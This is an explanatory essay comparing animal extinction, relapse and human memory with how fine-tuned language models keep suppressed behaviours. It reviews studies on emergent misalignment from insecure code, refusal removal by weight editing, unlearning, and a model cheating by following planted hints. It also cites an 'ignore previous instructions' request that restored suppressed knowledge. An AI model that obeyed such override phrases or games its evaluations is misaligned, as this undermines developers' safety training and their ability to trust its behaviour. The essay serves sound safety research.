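Changing the prompt can also recover an ability that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. In 2024, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan found that fine-tuned language models sometimes regained a lost ability when they received the same request in another language. They argued that fine-tuning had mostly changed which task the model performed in response to a prompt. A translated prompt was less similar to the fine-tuning examples, so this change affected it less.

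This shows that the ability survived, but not that the foreign language was a cue for it. The old behaviour returned because the cue for the new one was missing. Similarly, the rhyming chatbot imagined earlier might rhyme about any topic its prose training didn't cover. Animals can show a related effect called renewal, in which a fear returns outside the place where they learned that it was no longer justified.

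Both explanations could apply to a later result from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Misaligned answers became very rare on ordinary questions, but were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the model was told to format its answers as Python strings. That instruction resembles the insecure-code training and differs from the helpful conversations. Testing an equally unusual format unrelated to code would separate the two explanations. If that format produced misaligned answers just as often, the resemblance to code would not explain the result.

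### Memory for text in the prompt

Several studies that find human-like memory effects in language models test recall from the prompt. The model reads a list and answers questions about it while the list is still in the prompt, so the results are not evidence about whether training leaves a lasting trace in the weights.

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 read a list of facts about who was where, then judged whether combinations of person and place had been on it. With 32 facts, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 91.5% when each person and place appeared in two facts instead of one. This resembles the human fan effect, but a larger test with invented objects and places showed that the model hadn't lost the facts. As the number of facts per item rose from 1 to 20, it still recognised 97% to 99% of the studied pairs, but the share of new combinations of familiar items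 that it wrongly accepted rose from 17% to 53%.

In a 1983 experiment on people, false alarms also rose, from 9% with one fact per item to 22% with four, but recognition of the studied facts did not consistently decline. This fits models of memory in which familiarity adds up over everything similar on the list. It fits ACT-R less well, because in ACT-R each extra fact should weaken the evidence for the studied ones.

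The other similarities were weaker:

| Effect | What people do | What GPT-4.1 did |
|---|---|---|
| List length | Recognition declines little or not at all in well-controlled studies | Accuracy fell as the list grew from 32 to 40 facts |
| List strength | Repeating some items doesn't impair recognition of the rest | Repeating one fact had little effect on the others |
| False memory | People often "remember" a word that fits the list but wasn't on it, such as "sleep" after "bed" and "tired" | It accepted 11.4% of such words, against 5.3% of other new words |

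The paper counts the effect of list length as a similarity to people, but the effect is closer to a difference, judging by the paper's own summary of the human research. Two smaller open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, rejected every word designed to produce a false memory.

Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, also tested learning within the prompt. They repeated a pair of tokens many times and measured how often the model predicted the second from the first. All six models eventually reached 90% to 100% accuracy. Llama 2's accuracy then fell after about 40 repetitions and Mistral's after about 3,000, although the text still fitted in the context.

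The researchers also compared the activations for the two tokens before and after this learning. Pairs that were initially moderately similar became less similar, as one theory of the human hippocampus predicts. This change was larger when the second token resembled many others in the model's vocabulary, which suggests that competition between possible answers matters here too. These changes last only as long as the context, whereas the theory concerns lasting changes in the brain.

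### A cue that changes the landscape

In the Hopfield network, a 1982 model of associative memory, each neuron repeatedly adjusts to the others until the network settles. Physicists describe this as a ball rolling downhill into one of several valleys, each representing a stored memory. The cue sets where the ball starts. UC Santa Barbara's *Energy and memory* describes a 2025 model by Simone Betteti, Francesco Bullo and colleagues in which the cue keeps acting during retrieval and reshapes the valleys.

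For example, suppose a network has stored "cat" and "dog" as unrelated patterns, and its current state overlaps with "cat" by 0.25 and with "dog" by 0.75. Where the two patterns have different values for a neuron, the neuron takes the value from the pattern with the larger product of strength and overlap. If both patterns have strength 1, the products are 0.25 for "cat" and 0.75 for "dog", so the network settles on "dog". Now suppose the sight of a cat's tail changes the strengths to 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". The products become 0.225 and 0.075, and the network settles on "cat" even though it started closer to "dog". In the full model, noise also helps by moving the network out of shallow valleys.

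Bullo says that large language models "don't really model memories" because a prompt goes in and an output comes out, which isn't how animals handle memories. Betteti adds that our experience is continuous and doesn't restart with each input. This is a largely fair description of how a chatbot works, but it doesn't count against cue-dependent storage in the weights, since the Hitler persona depended on both past training and the current cue. The researchers see a connection between their model and attention, and hope the two approaches can be reconciled.

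### Predicting which cues will work

Every language model's output depends on its input, so "the prompt activated a latent behaviour" may mean only that. The claim is more informative if it can be used to predict which untried prompts will also activate the behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) based such a prediction on the model's activations just before it starts to answer. They expected a prompt to revive a suppressed behaviour if it produced activations similar to those from the inoculated training examples.

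The researchers tested two Qwen models, with about 7 and 14 billion weights, on harmful advice and on writing in capitals. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without an added prompt and 48.1% of the time with the prompt from training. The researchers measured the activations and the behaviour on different sets of questions. They calculated how well each kind of similarity ranked the prompts by how much of the behaviour they revived. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score means the ranking tends to be reversed.

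| Behaviour and model | Similar activations | Similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, smaller model | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful advice, larger model | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, smaller model | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, larger model | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Activations clearly predicted the behaviour's return better than text similarity did, but the comparison was easier for activations to win than it looks. Some of the prompts for capitals told the model not to use them. Their text closely resembles the training prompt, so text similarity was likely to rank them too high. Many of the effective prompts also asked for the behaviour outright, and a model with no special training might obey them too, so similar activations could reflect similar requests. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and don't show that the activations cause the behaviour to return.

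A stricter test would use only prompts that don't request the behaviour, and subtract how often each prompt produces it in a model without the earlier training. Dubiński's honest-assistant prompt would qualify, as would the question about a fishing trip if the original model answered it harmlessly. The experimenter would rank new prompts by their activations before seeing any answers. They could also test whether shifting the activations towards the training state revives the behaviour when the prompt stays the same. Dubiński's results also differ widely between random seeds, even though the prompts are identical. If activations predicted which of those models would respond to "be funny", "cue-based activation" would explain a difference that the wording of the prompt can't.

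## Whether training a behaviour away resembles extinction in animals

When a model does something unwanted, developers usually train it to do something else. Psychologists have used a similar procedure, called extinction, on animals for about a century. They have found several ways the old behaviour comes back, and each suggests a test for a model.

### Why extinction is not erasure

A rat that hears a tone before every electric shock soon freezes at the tone alone. If the experimenter then keeps playing the tone without shocks, the rat gradually stops freezing. The influential Rescorla–Wagner model explains this as unlearning, in which the animal stores the strength of the link between tone and shock, and enough tones without shocks bring that strength back to zero. According to *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017), researchers now widely accept that this explanation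 is wrong, because the response can return in several ways.

| Effect | What brings the response back in an animal | Nearest test for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | A change of surroundings after extinction | Prompts unlike those that trained the behaviour away |
| Spontaneous recovery | The passage of time | The same prompts at a later date |
| Reinstatement | The shock or food on its own, without the cue | A sample of the unwanted output |
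| Rapid reacquisition | A few new pairings, fewer than the animal first needed | Retraining on the original behaviour |

*Context and behavioral processes in extinction* (Bouton, 2004) reviews evidence that extinction leaves the original learning in place and adds new learning that depends heavily on context. A rat that learns to expect a shock after a tone, and then hears the tone repeatedly without the shock, ends up with two memories of the tone. It retrieves the memory that predicts a shock almost anywhere, but retrieves the one that predicts no shock mainly where extinction took place.

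Extinction may still erase some of the original learning. Myers, Ressler and Davis, in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, discuss evidence that extinction also weakens connections in the amygdala that fear learning had strengthened, and they link the mechanism of extinction to how long ago the animal learned the fear. Bouton, Maren and McNally, in *Behavioral and Neurobiological Mechanisms of Pavlovian and Instrumental Extinction Learning*, conclude that extinction does not depend "substantially" on erasure, which does not rule out some erasure.

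The newer debate is about why animals relapse. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, argue that relapse is a way of searching. Flowers refill with nectar and prey comes out of hiding, so an animal that erased what it knew about an empty feeding place would miss food there later. In people, the same tendency is a problem for exposure therapy. Between 19% and 62% of patients whose fears subside during the therapy later relapse. Language models were not selected for returning to empty feeding places, so a relapse in a model needs a different explanation even if it looks the same.

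The effects may not share one cause in animals either. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* cites studies in which damage to the hippocampus eliminated renewal but not reinstatement, while damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to it, eliminated reinstatement but not renewal. Finding one effect in a network therefore gives little reason to expect the others.

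### Renewal in a new context

Even a tiny network can show renewal. Suppose its output is the sum of one weight for the tone and one for the room, with all weights starting at zero. Training in room A towards an outcome of 1 raises the weights for the tone and room A to 0.5 each. The experimenter then trains the response away by setting the outcome to 0, either in room B or in room A.

| Extinction in | Tone | Room A | Room B | Response in A | Response in B | Response in a new room |
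|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room B | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Room A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After extinction in room B, the tone keeps half its weight, which the negative weight of room B cancels. The response therefore returns in room A and, more weakly, in a new room. After extinction in room A, the network is identical to one that never learned anything. However, Anselme and Güntürkün describe an experiment in which rats learned and lost a fear in the same place, then froze again in a new one. If a model showed that kind of renewal, this sum of weights would not be enough to explain it.

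Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, found renewal in a deep network that used images of the view ahead to steer a simulated agent through a T-shaped maze. For 200 trials under white light, the left arm held a reward, and the agent learned to go there. The light then turned blue and the reward was removed, and the agent quickly stopped going left. When the white light came back, still without a reward, the agent went left again before it gradually stopped. If the light stayed white throughout, the response did not return.

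This depended strongly on replay, which kept the network practising the rewarded white trials during the blue phase. A language model gets no such practice of its old behaviour if developers fine-tune it on new examples alone. Anselme and Güntürkün report that an earlier network of this type showed no renewal without replay. *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, the study of that network, predicts that animals also learn to represent contexts through replay.

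Language models show something similar without such rehearsal. Dubiński's model, for example, was trained on insecure code and then on helpful conversations, and it misbehaved more often when the prompt resembled the code training. The parallel is closest when only the context holds a behaviour back. *DUET* (2026) reports a test that used questions about Harry Potter and scored how much of the unwanted knowledge a model revealed. An instruction placed before the question cut the score from 40.0 to 4.5, but adding a request to ignore previous instructions raised it back to 37.6. When the researchers trained the instruction's effect into the weights, the same request raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3. However, this request is only one easy attack, and retraining might recover far more.

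Sometimes the suppression hardly spreads beyond the questions used in training. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 21 two-choice tasks, then trained it on randomly chosen answers. On tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on new questions fell towards 50%, the level expected from complete forgetting. On new questions from an easy science set, the model still scored 86%, although its answers to the questions used in training had become close to random. Neither using 100 examples instead of 1,000 nor training on wrong answers instead of random ones made much difference.

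How far forgetting spread didn't follow how similar the test was to the training. Models trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly, but began to guess on the sentence task. How much a model forgot depended mostly on the task it was tested on, rather than the task it was trained to forget. Forgetting spread somewhat more when the model had been less confident and when its activations varied less between questions. Even where forgetting spread well, a probe could still read the right answers from the activations. Context-dependent extinction explains why suppression might stay local, but it doesn't predict that suppression would spare similar questions and affect a different task.

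### Recovery with time, and recovery with training

In a classic experiment, dogs that had stopped salivating at the sound of a metronome started again after a break of minutes to hours. Anselme and Güntürkün report that this recovery is stronger after longer breaks and weaker with each repetition, but that rats have shown it even after more than a hundred extinction attempts.

A behaviour can't return in a model with fixed weights just because time has passed. Given the same input and settings, the model assigns the same probabilities next year as today. Its sampled answers do vary, so a rare behaviour can seem to come back when people have only asked more often. If a model misbehaves in one answer in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that a test of 100 answers will include no misbehaviour, while a test of 10,000 will almost certainly include some.

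Some psychologists treat elapsed time as part of the context, which would make spontaneous recovery a form of renewal. A behaviour could in principle return in the same way in a chatbot whose instructions include today's date, if every example used to train the behaviour away carried an earlier date. An experimenter could test this by changing the date in the prompt instead of waiting.

Developers are more likely to see a behaviour return after further training on something else. For instance, the networks of Kodama and colleagues regained a deleted rule while training only on the other rules. This resembles recovery with time, since nobody retrained the behaviour, but the new weight changes cause the return. A copy saved before the extra training would still not show the behaviour, however long it was stored.

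### Reminders and relearning

Rats that have stopped working for cocaine start again after a single free injection. The closest equivalent for a language model is a prompt that contains the opening of an unwanted answer, which the model then has to continue. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model may have little protection once an answer has started badly.

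The resemblance to reinstatement is loose. Unlike a free injection, which involves no lever pressing, the opening of a bad answer is already part of the behaviour, and language models generally continue a text the way it began.

Animals can also relapse when a replacement behaviour is no longer rewarded. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) calls this resurgence. Softmax alone could produce something similar in a model. Suppose a model gives a polite refusal a score of 4, an old harmful answer 1 and a third answer 0. The harmful answer then has a probability of about 5%. If later training lowers the refusal's score to 0 because users complained about too many refusals, the probability of the harmful answer rises to 58%, although its score hasn't changed. A developer who trains a model to refuse less should therefore test again for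 the behaviour that the refusals replaced.

Rapid reacquisition has the best-supported counterpart in neural networks, because it is a form of savings (faster relearning), which networks also show. Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, describe how quickly drug taking restarts once the drug is available again. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, count rapid reacquisition among the signs that extinction depends on context, so the setting may contribute to this speed in animals.

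### A condition that outlasts the behaviour

A rat whose response to a tone has been extinguished can still hear the tone. An experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct tested whether a model likewise still registers the condition for a behaviour it no longer shows. Each prompt contained an invented user profile, with details such as age, education and employment, and a request to explain some topic. The researcher trained the model to use a word like "surprising" in its explanation only if the profile satisfied a complicated rule. After 100,000 examples, the model followed the rule about 99% of the time. The researcher then trained it on normal explanations for every profile, and it almost entirely stopped using the word.

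A probe predicted from the model's activations whether a profile satisfied the rule. Its accuracy on the original model was as high as 74%, because some single details, such as the user's gender, correlate with the rule. Accuracy rose to 100% after the first training. It was still about 90% once the behaviour had gone, and about 85% after 10,000 normal examples.

So the second training didn't simply undo the first. The result is otherwise hard to interpret, and the researcher considered it fairly uninformative. The probe doesn't show that the condition was still connected to the word, and showing that would take a retraining test. The researcher also trained only a small set of added weights, and full training might have disturbed more.

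### Behaviour that returns although the edit remains

A developer can also suppress a behaviour by editing the weights directly. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this to refusals in five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations over prompts that it refuses and over prompts that it answers, and took the difference as the direction, d, that represents refusal. They then removed some or all of what the weights W contribute along that direction:

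edited weights = W − a × d × dᵀ × W

The value of *a* is 1 for full removal and smaller for partial removal. The researchers then gave the models routine further training, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model scores the answers. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After training on examples | After RLHF |
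|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect after training on examples and 2% after RLHF. The two kinds of training used different data, so this isn't a fair comparison. Only about one in a thousand example answers was a refusal, but that seems to have been enough to weaken the edit. A second edit, which made answers shorter, kept 73% of its effect on average after the same training, though this varied widely between models. Little in the training data opposed this second edit.

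Further training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run. Glass and colleagues infer that the models developed other routes to refusal, but didn't trace them.

A simple example shows how such a small reversal can restore a response. Suppose the response depends on 100 inputs, all of them active, and that one input has a weight of 1 while the others have weights of 0. An edit sets the weight of 1 to 0, which removes the response. Gradient descent then raises all 100 weights equally, and the response is fully restored when each reaches 0.01. Training has undone only 1% of the edit, so a developer who found the edit still largely in place could not conclude that the behaviour was gone.

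This differs somewhat from relapse after extinction. In renewal, the animal leaves the place where the suppression applies, whereas here the suppression stayed and training worked around it. We also don't know whether the old ability to refuse came back. Testing that would require a control model that had never learned to refuse, to measure how quickly it learned from the same examples.

### Training that makes suppression last

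If suppression is shallow because training covers only the start of an answer, practice at recovering partway through a bad answer should deepen it. He and colleagues tested this with a method called PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). They collected bad answers from a misbehaving model, cut them off at random points, and had the model continue from there as well as from ordinary prompts. The model produced several continuations from each starting point, and training favoured those that scored above the average for that point.

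The method was tested on two kinds of misbehaviour. One model cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a wrong hint in the prompt. Before suppression, the hint turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one 70.3% of the time. The other model had been trained on insecure code and gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of general questions. The figures below are for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion weights. GRPO is the same kind of reinforcement learning without the cut-off answers.

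| Method | Cheating after suppression | Cheating after unrelated reasoning training | Misaligned after suppression | Misaligned after retraining on 6,000 insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on good answers | 6.0% | 11.5% | 3.6% | 17.4% |
| GRPO | 6.3% | 12.7% | 0.75% | Below 1% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% | 0.0% | Near 0% |

With 18,000 insecure-code examples, misalignment reached 3.2% after GRPO and stayed near zero after PEARL. The cheating test had 200 questions and counted only those the model answered correctly without the hint, so 1.7% is about two questions and 3.8% about four. The methods ranked somewhat differently on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where plain training on good answers held up better than PEARL after retraining on larger amounts of the cheating data.

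This kind of resistance differs from erasure. If the misalignment had only been erased, the model should relearn it about as easily as the original model learned it. The original reached 29.5% misalignment after training on the same sort of code, but the PEARL model's misalignment barely rose. PEARL appears to have added something that opposes the behaviour, as extinction does, but with a broader effect than most extinction has.

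### Rebuilding the network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that even perfect behaviour reveals little about what remains in a model's weights. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both Korean and English text, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

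When the researchers retrained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the other two. The network that had started from random weights took about as long as the one that had never seen Korean. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division. Networks with equal outputs had therefore retained very different amounts of the removed skill, depending on the weights they started from.

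An English-only model to copy is often impractical to obtain, because it requires retraining without the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed a skill with ordinary methods and trained a fresh network on the suppressed model's outputs, a form of distillation. The fresh network relearned the skill more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a network that had never learned it. Distillation helped less when the suppression had worked poorly, as with one method that cut the model's accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62% and left 6.8% on multiplication and division.

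Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed one and repairing it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

The network doesn't change when α is 0, and it starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. Larger values of α slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, the method made the network as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. On Gemma-2-2B, a model that Lee and colleagues hadn't trained themselves, it made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 5%. They suspect the repair was too short.

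Extinction has no equivalent of training a new model on the outputs of one whose behaviour has been corrected. A therapist can change what a patient does, but can't remove the old fear by having a new brain learn from the patient's improved behaviour.

### Judging whether a behaviour has gone

A developer can run the following tests in order, giving each one to a control model that never learned the behaviour as well.

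1. Test unrelated abilities. If they have collapsed, the absence of the behaviour means little.
2. Try many prompts, including some like the original training and some unlike the training that removed the behaviour. If it appears more often than in the control, the suppression depends on context.
3. Start the model partway into the old behaviour. If it carries on more often than the control, training has protected only the openings of its answers.
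4. Compare the probabilities of the old answers, and the accuracy of probes. A difference from the control shows that something of the earlier training remains, though perhaps nothing that could bring the behaviour back. No difference settles little.
5. Train a copy on unrelated material and repeat the second test. If the behaviour returns in the copy but not in the control, the suppression won't survive ordinary updates.
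6. Retrain a copy on the behaviour itself, measuring often from the first few steps. Relearning faster than the control reveals a usable trace. Relearning more slowly suggests added resistance, which may hide a trace. If the two learn at the same speed and none of the earlier tests found a difference, the developer has the best available evidence of removal.

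## What human memory does that a trained network does not

Recalling a memory can change it, so psychologists may alter a person's memory by testing it. A developer can ask a chatbot ten thousand questions in search of an old behaviour without changing its weights. Human memories also change during sleep and fade with time, and they often include where and when something happened. Each of these differences can lead someone who relies on the analogy to expect something that a network won't do.

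### Recalling a memory can change it

The simplest effect of recalling something is that it becomes easier to recall again. In *Post-retrieval noradrenergic activation impairs subsequent memory depending on cortico-hippocampal reactivation*, Heinbockel, Leicht and colleagues (2025) taught people word-picture pairs and, a day later, showed them half of the words as cues. On the third day, people did much better on pairs they had recalled correctly the day before than on pairs that had not been cued (2.05 versus 1.14, where 0 is chance). Part of this gap comes from selection, because the first score leaves out the cued pairs that people got wrong, which were probably harder to begin with.

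According to the theory of reconsolidation, recalling a memory makes it unstable, so the brain has to store it again. A drug that blocks this second storage should therefore weaken the memory permanently. Experiments on rats around 2000 supported the theory and raised hopes of treating phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder.

Later attempts have often failed. Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, ran seven experiments with four drugs, including an exact repetition of a well-known study. Rats that had learned to fear a tone heard it again without a shock and received a drug at about the same time. In later tests they were as afraid as untreated rats. The combined results were about ten times as probable if the drugs did not cause amnesia as if they did.

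The drugs did have other effects, such as slowing weight gain, so the doses weren't simply too low. But the researchers also gave one drug straight after the original training, when any theory would predict an effect, and it still failed to weaken the fear. The injections may therefore not have disrupted storage of the fear at all.

*Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* found signs that journals had published mainly the successful rodent experiments. In people, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, could not reproduce a result from their own laboratory. In a related method that needs no drug, the experimenter presents the feared cue once as a reminder, ten minutes before extinction, to make the memory unstable. According to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*,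 only a minority of later studies confirmed the original benefit, and in one with 244 participants the fear returned with or without the reminder.

Reminding people of an old memory seems to let new material into it. *Controlling unwanted memories* describes an experiment in which people learned a set of 20 objects and, two days later, a second set. The experimenters reminded some of them of the first set before they learned the second. When these people later recalled the first set, they included objects from the second.

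Shortly before the cues on the second day, Heinbockel's group also gave some people yohimbine, which raises noradrenaline, and others the stress hormone cortisol or a placebo. Blood pressure in the yohimbine group rose only about 70 minutes later, well after the cueing had ended. Neither drug affected memory for the cued pairs overall. Yohimbine impaired memory only for pairs that people had recalled quickly and with strong activity in the left hippocampus. The same drug slowed forgetting in the mice described earlier, but those mice received it straight after learning.

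If the drug had disrupted the original memory, its effect should have depended on how closely brain activity during recall matched activity during learning, but it did not. Heinbockel and colleagues therefore think that recall created a new trace and that the drug disrupted this one, though they call the interpretation speculative. Both sides of the dispute agree that recall changes what is stored, but they disagree about whether it alters the original trace or adds a new one.

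Answering a question normally leaves a language model's weights unchanged. The answer stays in the conversation and can influence later replies, so a leading question can mislead a chatbot for the rest of a session, but a new session starts from the same weights. Safety testers therefore don't normally strengthen a bad behaviour by repeatedly provoking it, and a fact doesn't weaken because nobody asks about it.

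Recall would change the two-key memory from earlier in a human-like way if the memory stored each answer, with its cue, as a new pair. With both original pairs stored at strength 1, the weights are (0.4, −0.8), and the cues k1 and k2 return 0.4 and −0.4. After one recall with k1, the weights become (0.8, −0.8). k1 then returns 0.8 and k2 returns −0.16, so recall has strengthened the first association and weakened the second. Something similar can happen to a chatbot if its developer later trains it on its own conversations.

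### Memories that move after learning

In the 1950s, surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus to stop his seizures. As Quanta Magazine's *The Usefulness of a Memory Guides Where the Brain Saves It* recounts, Molaison kept his vocabulary and his childhood memories, but a nurse who cared for him for ten years had to introduce herself every morning. His case helped establish that new memories form in the hippocampus and that the neocortex gradually takes them over, a process called systems consolidation.

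The two stores are those in McClelland's theory of complementary learning systems, in which the fast-learning hippocampus gradually trains the slower neocortex. Researchers have found more and more lasting memories that continue to depend on the hippocampus, although they once assumed that all such memories moved to the neocortex.

Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, proposed that transferring every memory from the hippocampus to the neocortex would make the neocortex worse at predicting new situations. Their model has three networks. The teacher stands for the environment and produces examples that follow a fixed rule plus random noise. The notebook stands for the hippocampus and stores each example immediately. The student stands for the neocortex and learns by gradient descent from the examples the notebook replays.

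A version with a single number shows how replay can do harm. Suppose the predictable part of an outcome has an average squared size of 1 and the noise has an average squared size of N. The notebook holds one experience, in which the two are added together. Replay moves the student's prediction a fraction f of the way from 0 to that recorded outcome. The student's average squared error about the predictable part is then:

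error = (1 − f)² + f² × N

The first term is what the student has yet to learn, and the second is noise it has learned by mistake. The error is smallest when f = 1 ÷ (1 + N).

| Noise (N) | Best fraction to transfer | Error at that fraction | Error after full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |

A student that learned nothing would have an error of 1 in every row, so at the highest noise level full transfer is far worse than none. The rows show the three noise levels that Sun, Advani and colleagues simulated in detail, and their larger model behaved in much the same way. The researchers suggest that the brain stops the transfer when more of it would increase the error. The notebook still has the details, so a person can remember a freak event without coming to expect it.

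The theory requires something in the brain to judge when to stop replay, and nobody has yet shown what that is. In the model, one way to do this is to keep a tenth of the examples out of replay and stop when the student's errors on them start to rise. Developers of neural networks do the same with a validation set. But a language model has no notebook for the exceptions, so whatever it learns from a one-off passage goes into the same weights as everything else. Going by the human theory, one would expect those weights to keep only what generalises, but Eichin and colleagues' models could recite some rare passages.

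Much of the replay takes place during sleep. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 neurons or small groups of neurons in 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In the evening, each patient learned a story about people and things that some of these neurons responded to. During deep sleep, those neurons became active together again, closely enough in time to change the connections between them. They did not follow the order of the story, although in rodents, neurons that represent places do replay sequences.

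The patients recalled 98.7% of the story's items in their last evening test and 93.9% the next morning. Because these scores were so close to the maximum, the study could hardly show whether more reactivation led to better memory. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* cites evidence that replay also occurs during restful wakefulness, and *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* reports that replay of learned skills does not depend on the hippocampus.

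A saved model does not change between training runs, so knowledge added by fine-tuning on Friday will be no better integrated on Monday unless someone trains the model over the weekend. Replay can help networks, as in Mouchon's image classifier, but a developer has to store the old examples and schedule the training.

### Forgetting with time

Ebbinghaus's memory of his syllables faded quickly, although he wasn't trying to learn anything that would replace them. It is hard to say how much of this forgetting was due to time itself, because people are always taking in something new while awake. Some researchers used to think that sleep helps memory only by keeping out new experiences. *Does overnight memory consolidation support next-day learning?* notes that most now think sleep plays an active role.

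A network that nobody is training forgets nothing. A forgetting curve for a network therefore needs training, not time, on its horizontal axis.

Expecting a model to forget unused knowledge, as people often do, could be dangerous. Suppose a company releases a model's weights and then finds that the model can help with making a weapon. A person who never used such knowledge might gradually lose it, but the model won't, however long the company waits. A more common problem is that outdated knowledge persists. A person who moves house eventually stops giving out the old phone number, but a model without newer information will still name a minister who left office years ago, as confidently as before.

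### Remembering when and where

Many people can describe a particular dinner years later, although it happened only once, and may remember who told them a piece of news there. Psychologists call this episodic memory. Episodic memory and memory for general facts together make up explicit memory, which depends heavily on the hippocampus. Implicit memory covers skills, habits and conditioned responses, and relies more on other structures. Molaison showed the difference when he got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had done it before.

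The brain may have a special mechanism for learning from one event. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a recently discovered way that connections between neurons can change over several seconds. The older rule, "neurons that fire together, wire together," doesn't cover periods that long.

In *Position*, a paper on memory and artificial general intelligence, Park (2026) argues that language models resemble implicit memory much more than hippocampal memory. Training changes the weights gradually, over many examples. It spreads information across large parts of the network, while the hippocampus uses small groups of neurons that overlap little. Errors drive the learning, as they do in habits formed through reward. A prompt triggers the next word automatically, without bringing back an earlier episode.

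Verbatim recall can fit Park's view that a model's memory is implicit, even though a model that reproduces a page word for word looks like a person reciting from explicit memory. A pianist can play a piece by habit and be unable to write down the notes, and one of Park's examples of implicit memory is predicting the next note of a rehearsed melody. Passages that occur many times in the training data fit this comparison well. But Park describes implicit memory as needing numerous repetitions, and Eichin and colleagues' models could recite some passages after at most five occurrences. Some of those passages may have been easy to guess or similar to other text, so they are a problem for Park's view but don't refute it.

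Two other parts of the comparison are weaker than they look. Surprise also improves people's memory for individual pictures, so learning from errors is not unique to habits. Park counts general knowledge as explicit memory, yet language models can give the same fact in answer to many differently worded questions, which a fixed link between a stimulus and a response would not allow.

Memory for sources supports Park better. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, probes did little better than chance at identifying which stage of training had contained a question. People often get the source wrong too, as the experiment with two sets of objects shows, but they usually have some memory of an episode to consult. A user who asks a chatbot where it learned a fact may get a plausible book title that has nothing to do with its training. If the chatbot looked up a document before answering,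 there is a record to check.

Park's comparison is about a model's weights. The model's context behaves differently, since a model can read an invented name once and repeat it correctly several pages later. Park also concludes that strategic planning and symbolic reasoning can't arise from implicit learning alone. That doesn't follow from the comparison, because the fact that two systems learn in similar ways doesn't determine what either can learn to do.

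### Protecting old memories from new ones

Replay is one way to learn new things without losing old ones. The brain may also do this by controlling which connections can change. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) gives more detail on the modelling study mentioned earlier, by Sebastian Onasch and colleagues. Each neuron in their model has several branches, called dendrites. Inhibitory neurons allow learning on some branches and block it on others, depending on the context, so the same neuron can belong to several memories, each using different branches. In simulations, the model could retrieve a whole memory from part of a pattern.

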